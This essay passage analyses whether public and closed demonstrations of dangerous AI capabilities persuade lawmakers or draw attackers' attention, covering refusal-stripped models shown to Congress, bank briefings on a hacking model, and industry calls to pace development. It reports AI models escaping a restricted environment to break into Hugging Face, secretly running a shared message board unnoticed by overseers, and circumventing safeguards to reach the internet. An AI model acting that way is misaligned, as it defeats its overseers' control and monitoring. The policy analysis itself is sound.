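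These limits matter because the result is easy to repeat. CeSIA's *Misuse Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes it twice on the same page, adding both times that a US commission concluded in 2024 that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapons beyond existing sources of information. A busy reader will probably remember only the story about the students.

Later studies included the missing comparison. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without chatbots. Both groups could use the internet, and both spent up to eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without.

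The chatbots may still have helped, since the group using them got further on most of the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. AI helped much more on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that it raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. An hour of questions and answers resembles the computer tasks much more than laboratory work, so it probably gave an exaggerated impression of what a novice could make. Models have also improved since mid-2025, so the laboratory result may already be out of date.

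Hong and colleagues also found that, over the course of the trial, participants who had chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while those who didn't became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Legislators who watch a short demonstration are more like the participants without chatbots.

Soice and colleagues decided that publishing was a tolerable risk because none of the viruses in question was likely to cause a pandemic. This reasoning addresses the data hazard reasonably well but not the attention hazard, since a malicious reader could still learn that a chatbot was worth asking. No known attacker has credited the paper with the idea, but an attacker would have little reason to do so.

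The paper recommended having outsiders test models before release, removing the most dangerous publications from training data, and screening all orders for synthetic DNA. Any later rule on DNA screening would be hard to credit to the exercise, because the paper describes the importance of screening as well known since 2006. The exercise may have given people who already wanted screening a more persuasive example.

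### Unrestricted models in Congress

Some demonstrations simulate attacks on members of their audience. CivAI, a nonprofit, showed California legislative staff simulated phishing emails, compromising deepfakes and scandalous news articles, all made with public tools and information from the web. Josh Lowenthal, a member of the State Assembly, agreed to let CivAI use his likeness, and afterwards called the presentation a "wake-up call for policymakers", according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. Because he had consented, CivAI could show a realistic attack without actually attacking anyone. The demonstration also revealed little to criminals, who could already buy or download the same tools.

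On 22 April 2026, NCITE held a closed session in Washington for all members of the House of Representatives. It let them question "abliterated" models, which have been stripped of the mechanism that makes a model refuse. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Another member, Gabe Evans, said the models answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026), which reprints Politico's report, adds that NCITE concealed the models' names.

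The model's speed and fluency impressed the members, but neither shows that its advice was good. Advice on nuclear bombs is of little use to anyone without a state's resources. At a second session in September, a congressional staffer who had received a plan for a terrorist attack asked the model whether to go ahead, and it replied "Yes, you should", which appalled the staffers. But a model altered to stop it refusing will tend to agree, so the exchange is weak evidence of how a person would behave after reading it.

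Members did learn from the sessions that such models exist. Don Bacon, whose district includes NCITE's headquarters, had not known of them. NCITE counts more than 5,000, up from none in 2023. Anyone can run one on their own computer without leaving a record with a company, so a law that applies only to companies' chatbots would not cover them.

Evidence that the demonstrations changed any vote is hard to find. August Pfluger told reporters in April that the models were "really scary", but Control Plane's *The DHS Introduces House Members to Jailbroken AI* (2026) reports that he had written a bill on terrorists' use of generative AI and requested an audit before the demonstration. Texas Scorecard's *Legislation to Combat AI Threats by Terrorists Unanimously Passes US House* reports the bill's passage. The best-documented result of the April demonstration is that Congress invited NCITE to give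 another one.

A real incident seems to have had more influence, though the dates are again a reason for caution. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a restricted environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, as Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the draft was dated 13 July, before Hugging Face made the incident public, so the bill may not have been a response to it. The incident better explains the bills on AI agents that followed, such as the one in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging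 Face breach* (2026).

The April session was closed, but reporters received some of the research during it and members described the session to them afterwards. The public therefore learned that unrestricted models exist and are easy to get, but not which ones Congress had used. According to the committee, extremists were already turning to such models. Some readers may still have gone looking for one. Websites that host these models often count downloads, so a researcher could compare the weeks before and after 22 April with the same weeks for ordinary models. This would show whether the news coverage increased interest, though it would not identify any terrorists among the people downloading the models.

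### Briefings on Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking, which it withheld from the public. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest American banks to make sure they were protecting their systems. Five attended. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported the meeting three days later. By then, the Bank of Canada had held its own meeting about the model.

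The warning came from people the banks could not ignore, and it probably needed no demonstration. A letter from the banks' regulators would not have conveyed the same urgency. The meeting also brought the technology new users. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell described the meeting in a memo that advised companies to consider how they could use leading AI models to improve their own security.

The meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student in law, argues in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (Yale Journal on Regulation) that this leaves the people most affected unable to verify the grounds for the warning. If hackers later break into one of the banks, its shareholders may claim that it ignored a warning, and nobody will be able to show what the warning said. Shah proposes that agencies give everyone who attends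 a confidential written summary, which each bank would pass to its board's risk committee.

A summary would show what officials said, but somebody independent has to examine the model to establish whether it was true. Anthropic had published a long description of Mythos Preview by then, and the UK AI Security Institute tested it separately, so outsiders had something to check. When a company privately briefs officials about a model nobody else has heard of, they have only the company's word. The company can also choose what to show, and it may be trying to win a contract or influence a law.

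OpenAI and Anthropic each briefed the House Homeland Security Committee in April, and OpenAI said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). On 13 May, Anthropic gave the Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Mythos reasoning through software flaws.

The closed briefing for the House Homeland panel did not persuade Congress to restrict such models. GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) quotes a committee aide who said that it "reinforced the urgency" of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies so that the agencies could repair flaws first. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* quotes another attendee, who said that members of both parties concentrated on preserving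 America's lead, which "basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power".

The main way a demonstration can backfire with officials is that they see a capability is powerful and conclude that their own side should have more of it. Al-Zawahiri recommended germ weapons in his memo for much the same reason. The comparison is limited, because defenders also need tools that find flaws. But at the time of the briefing, the National Security Agency, which breaks into other countries' systems as well as protecting American ones, reportedly had access to Mythos, while the agency that defends civilian networks did not have full access.

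The aide's account is also only one person's summary. Members discussed safeguards too, and the water systems that can't afford good security. Several important members missed the session, including the committee's senior Democrat and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee. The subcommittee held a public hearing on 4 June with witnesses from Google and elsewhere, and *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the transcript. The hearing was a modest result, but it let outsiders hear and dispute some of the arguments.

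### Persuading without a demonstration

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has relied mainly on talking to lawmakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, usually led by two staff members. By July 2026, more than 125 UK lawmakers backed the group's campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat, according to Fortune (2026). ControlAI also says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

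Part of this success must come from selection, since politicians who agree to an hour-long meeting about superintelligence are more open to the subject than those who decline. Politicians also give up very little by signing a statement. Still, the meetings worked much better than emails. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British supporters produced about 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

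Another advantage of a conversation over a demonstration is that the speaker can say what officials should do. In a meeting, ControlAI can make clear that it doesn't want the government to buy more AI. A conversation also reveals no capability, so it adds little to the attention hazard beyond the claim that superintelligence would be extremely powerful. That claim alone can draw some listeners toward the technology, as it did the founders of OpenAI.

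### Does seeing persuade more than reading?

The belief that people must see a danger to take it seriously has surprisingly weak experimental support.

*Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with pictures and a short text, all about international relations. The video was no more persuasive than the long text and slightly less persuasive than the text with pictures. All three were more persuasive than the short text. If this also holds for warnings about AI, much of the persuasiveness people attribute to video may come from the amount of detail. A good four-page summary could then persuade readers as well as an expensive film, though a film also reaches people who would never open the summary.

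*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment in which US state legislators found narratives about AI as persuasive as expert information. This supports using a concrete case, though the case can be described in writing rather than demonstrated. It also raises a concern about accuracy, because a vivid invented story may persuade legislators as well as a sound analysis does.

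Direct experience of AI can make people like it more. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 British adults use generative AI. Using it improved their attitudes towards the technology and did not make them feel more at risk, although they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Because they were using AI as a helpful tool, the result doesn't transfer directly to members of Congress watching it plan a kidnapping. It does fit the reaction to Mythos, which members saw doing something useful.

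Some evidence points the other way. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a small pilot, 79% of people said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with material on the subject. This evidence is weak, because people who have just read something alarming tend to say that it alarmed them. None of these studies followed a legislator from a demonstration to a vote. Researchers could do so with a few hundred legislators by inviting a random half to an early session and the rest to a later one, then comparing what the two groups did between the sessions.

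### Choosing a format

Written summaries can convey some of the same facts as a live session. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains in two sentences that sophisticated users can get unconstrained behaviour from open models and that policy must therefore address the consequences of misuse. The first point is much of what members learned from NCITE's laptops, and the second draws a conclusion for policy. The paper names classes of danger without showing how to cause them.

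| Format | Persuasive force | Exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed briefing with a live model | Strong reactions, but no known effect on a vote | Few details, though the press usually hears that it happened | Outsiders can't check it |
| Public film | Wide reach, but no stronger than a long text in one experiment | Everyone, including people who want the weapon | Invented scenes look like evidence |
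| Simulated attack on a consenting target | Makes the harm personal, though nobody has measured the effect | Little, if the tools are already public | Shows one success, not how often it works |
| Written summary | Good if it is detailed enough | Little, if it leaves out methods | Officials may not read it |

For most warnings to officials, I would start with a detailed summary and a conversation, and add a closed demonstration only if they doubt the capability exists. A public film makes sense when the public has to act, or when officials have heard the warning in private and done nothing.

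Presenters can make a demonstration less misleading by saying how often the model succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. A presenter who tries 20 times beforehand has an 88% chance of at least one success, and an audience that sees only that success will think the model is reliable. The presenter should also show what a person could do in the same time with a search engine. If the person could do about as well, the demonstration is not evidence of a new danger.

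It also helps to have an independent person choose the prompts and examine the results beforehand, in confidence. That person can tell officials about the failures, which a company or campaign group may be tempted to leave out. The presenter can then leave a written record, with the dangerous answers removed, of what the demonstration showed and what it does not establish.

Finally, the presenter should ask for something specific, such as money for DNA screening or a deadline for repairing hospital software. Anthropic's audience in May had to decide for itself what to do about Mythos, and its first suggestion to reporters was to get more of it.

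## Whether attention still matters when states and firms put AI first

A warning can draw in only those who are not already paying attention. By 2026, the governments and companies best able to build dangerous AI were already paying attention, so another warning might change very little of what they do. If this saturation argument is right, much of the caution about speaking publicly is out of date.

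A hypothetical example shows where the argument is strong. Suppose 20 states could develop a capability and 19 already pursue it, while 2,000 people would like to use it in a lone attack and only 100 are pursuing it. A warning could then draw in at most one more state but 1,900 more individuals. If it persuades one in ten of each group, it adds 190 lone attackers and, on average, a tenth of a state. The two effects would be equal only if a state's programme were 1,900 times as dangerous as a lone attacker's. That would be true for nuclear weapons, which no lone attacker can build, but probably not for a flaw in banking software.

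This calculation ignores how much effort each participant makes. A state that is already fully convinced AI matters can still have plenty of room to spend more on it. If the warning also led the 19 committed states to increase their efforts by 10%, it would add as much effort as 1.9 new programmes, or 19 times what it adds by recruiting.

### How much attention there already is

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls building AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history, and says roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. Large technology companies already know that AI is important, even without warnings about its dangers.

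American officials were paying attention to AI before most of the public was. Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* describes an exercise that Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, set up in 2022 to plan for an AI arms race with China, including the possible arrival of AGI. In October 2026, President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and keep America in the lead. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The United States also restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei has endorsed three bills on the subject.

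The public was paying attention too, partly because of electricity bills. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents opposed building data centres rapidly and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In other polls, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area. These figures show that people care about AI, but someone can object to a data centre without knowing anything about what its models can do.

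Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew wide public attention. Coxon, who had worked on the early stages of model training there and at OpenAI, wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the post had 169 million views by 13 September. When Jan Leike left OpenAI with a similar warning in May 2024, his post drew 6.1 million views, about one twenty-eighth as many.

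Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a post warning that "the world is in peril", which got roughly a million views in its first 48 hours. Attention did not grow steadily between his post and Coxon's. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's timing was better because opinion had turned against data centres by then. He also describes an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

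Coxon's reach is also hard to reconcile with the saturation argument. More senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and an audience that had fully absorbed it would have ignored Coxon. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. The public and politicians evidently knew about AI and could still be moved, though the next resignation may move them less.

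### What general attention leaves out

Institutions that pay close attention to AI can still be unaware of a particular technique. Congress debates AI constantly, but Congressman Don Bacon did not know of models stripped of their refusals until he saw them demonstrated. Intelligence agencies were already interested in both AI and codebreaking before December 2026, yet they still learned from the encryption warnings that the two had been combined successfully.

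A specific hint may be more useful to an actor who is already committed. In Bostrom's search argument, a warning helps the searcher by narrowing a long list of options. An amateur may do nothing with the shorter list, but a state with a hundred candidates and money for ten projects will use it at once. When attention is already saturated, vague warnings are therefore safer but precise ones are more dangerous, at least when the audience has laboratories and a budget.

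The same reasoning applies to companies. Every leading laboratory has to decide how to use a limited number of chips and researchers. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. Anthropic meant this as a warning that AI might soon build its own successors. A rival whose engineers still wrote most of their own code could also read it as evidence that the leader had found automated coding worthwhile. No company is known to have changed its plans for this reason, and most were automating their programming anyway, but the figure probably interested competitors more than the appeal for a pause did.

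Less is known about small groups than about other audiences. Nobody has surveyed potential attackers to find out what they think AI can do, so the 5% in the example could be badly wrong. The evidence on public attention doesn't help much. Readers of Coxon's post learned that an insider feared losing control of superintelligence, which is of no practical use to an extortionist. Even if everyone read posts like it, most would-be attackers could still be unaware of a particular method.

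### Warnings framed as a race

Warning people who are already competing that they might lose may also speed up the race. The best-known recent example is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him two months earlier from its team working on how to control future superintelligent systems. He argued that AGI was coming soon, that superintelligence would follow, and that the United States must not fall behind China.

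Aschenbrenner's essay is a good test of an attention hazard in Bostrom's strict sense because its ideas were not new. Fortune (2025) quotes an AI governance expert who said Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Ivanka Trump praised the essay on social media, and investors, policymakers and national security officials shared it. Scott Aaronson, who was at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, thought "some general or national security person" would read it and conclude that it required action.

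The essay's clearest effect was to attract investment. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund alongside it, and by October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Some of the first backers had known him or his writing for years, so they may have invested regardless. The essay more plausibly drew in Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor who called it "provocative" and invested his own money. The fund had grown to $45 billion before it collapsed in late July 2026, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026).

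The fund's effect on how fast anyone builds AI is indirect and probably much smaller than its size suggests. In 2025, when it was still at about $1.5 billion, a former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that it was already large enough to be "meaningfully providing capital". But the fund bet on companies already listed on the stock market, and someone who buys Intel shares or options from another investor gives Intel no money. Such purchases can still raise share prices and make it easier for companies to raise money later.

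In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, openly called for a race to AGI. The first of the 32 recommendations in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, MeriTalk reported. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He also advised the head of Palantir, a software company that sells to the government. The Reuters story noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategies (Martina and Tong, 2024).

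Critics pointed out that the report offered no evidence for Helberg's claim in its almost 800 pages. China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but a country can want a large AI industry without trying to build AGI. Even if China was not racing, the commission's warning could give Chinese officials who read it a reason to start.

False warnings have sped up an arms race before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. The alarm helped to justify a large build-up. The United States was already building missiles and focused its defence thinking almost entirely on them, so by the saturation argument the warning should have changed almost nothing. It had an effect because officials heard that they were losing, not just that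 missiles existed.

It is hard to establish whether the AI texts had a similar effect on policy. The commission published its report five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, so the essay could have influenced it, but Sullivan's exercise shows that the White House had been considering an AI arms race since 2022. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national project would involve, links to the commission's report, Ivanka Trump's post and Aschenbrenner's essay. These links show that people who wrote about such a project were reading one another, but not that any of them persuaded an undecided official.

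The government's later actions don't fit well with the idea that it was following Aschenbrenner. He expected it to take over the leading laboratories, but they are still private companies. He also asked, expecting a no, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records that in November 2025 the Trump administration authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to two companies in the Gulf, and that a data centre planned to reach 5 gigawatts was under construction in the Emirates. Either the essay had little influence on these decisions, or officials liked the part about winning and ignored the part about security. The sales also had commercial motives.

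Aaronson worried about the second possibility, telling Fortune that even if Aschenbrenner did not believe in accelerating at all costs, "his essay will be used by people who do". An author can't control which half of an argument readers remember, and readers are probably more likely to remember the half that supports their existing plans.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, warns against the race that Aschenbrenner's essay urged America to win. In its scenario, American and Chinese developers hurry towards superintelligence, and in one of the two endings the AI kills nearly everyone. A reader could conclude either that the race is a mistake or that superintelligence is two years away and China wants it. The scenario's influence on governments is harder to trace than that of Aschenbrenner's essay.

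The group's later writing removes that ambiguity, at least about what its members want. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. A Chinese official reading this plan would still see a threat to race, but would also see an offer to slow down together, which the commission's recommendation lacked.

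Of the three texts, Aschenbrenner's essay is the most likely to have moved anyone towards building AI, mainly because investors acted on it. There is only weak evidence that any of the three affected when a government started racing or how fast it moved. But the missile gap is a reason not to dismiss the possibility, and a small increase in effort by the United States or China would matter more than a new programme almost anywhere else.

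### Warnings followed by caution

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked for help to slow the development of the most advanced AI in a statement published on 28 July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and their number later reached 1,386.

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, so that a slowdown would be possible if it became necessary. It did not ask any company to slow down. The signatories said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Altman said the same week that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development.

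These people had worked on AI for years and already knew the risk well, so something other than first hearing about it must have changed their position. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In August, it emerged that the models had been sharing what amounted to a message board for months, and that OpenAI had noticed only after the break-in. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observed that many people became far more alarmed as they learned this.

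Amodei's account of his change of mind also gives more weight to events than to warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he writes that the 2023 proposals for a pause "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI might go wrong. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents, if equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet.

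The essay came out within days of Coxon's post, and paddo quotes Amodei as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". At most, the post hurried Amodei or made him go further, because he had signed the July statement six weeks before Coxon resigned. In this case, the answer to the first of the three questions about whether a warning drew someone in is yes, and the answer to the second is no.

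*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. He said that the company wanted time to improve its security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects that included alignment. Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

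*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on safety may be much smaller. Lifland's group estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thought the estimate was slightly too low. The group expected the shorter, 14-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept to it while AI took over that research.

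Self-interest may also explain the calls to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors in September and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that hold everyone at their present speed. This explains Amodei's call for industry-wide limits better than it explains the November delay, which applied only to Anthropic. The delay did set Anthropic back, although by Lifland's estimate perhaps not very much.

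Mowshowitz objects instead that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself. Amodei's strategy depends on Anthropic staying near the front so that other companies copy its safety practices. They may copy the practices, but they also have to keep up with its models. The July statement has a milder version of the same problem. It opens by saying that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. When over a thousand insiders confirm this, a government that doubted it has a new reason to hurry.

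Still, the best reading of these events is that concrete evidence made informed people more cautious after years of abstract argument had not. The earlier warnings may have helped them interpret that evidence. An engineer who had never heard of misalignment might have taken the Hugging Face break-in for a badly configured test. In 2024, the commission had compared AI development to the Manhattan Project to recommend a race. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, made the same comparison but warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

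### Who can still be moved

States with large AI programmes will learn almost nothing from a general statement that AI is dangerous or powerful, so the risk of drawing their attention to AI is a poor reason to withhold one. They can still learn from a warning which technique to pursue and how far they are behind their rivals. Anyone who warns them should leave out the technique where possible and check any claim that they are behind before repeating it, because officials may spend billions to close a gap that does not exist.

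Leading AI companies already employ people to worry about these risks. A detailed account of an accident can make these companies more careful, as it did in July. A figure for how much a method improved a model mostly helps them catch up, and writers can usually leave it out without weakening the lesson.

Investors already give AI as a whole nearly as much attention as they can, but they could still give more to the question of which companies will gain from it. A warning that includes a theory of who will win is also investment advice, and some readers will treat it only as that.

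The old caution still applies most fully to **lone attackers and small criminal groups**. They are numerous, and most have probably not thought of any given method, despite the headlines about superintelligence. The saturation argument therefore does not justify publishing a method on the grounds that "everyone knows about AI now".

Defenders are often as unaware of a dangerous capability as attackers are. If only 20% of water companies know that a certain model can break into their control systems, a warning can still reach the other 80%, no matter how many governments have an AI strategy. The case for warning the companies is very strong when every major state already pursues a capability but few water companies have heard of it. The warning can usually go to them directly.

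By late 2026, legislators and the public had heard that AI might kill everyone, and many believed it was at least possible, so another general warning will add less than Coxon's did. Those who want to use the existing attention would do better to ask for something specific, as the July signatories did, and to say what other countries would have to do in return.
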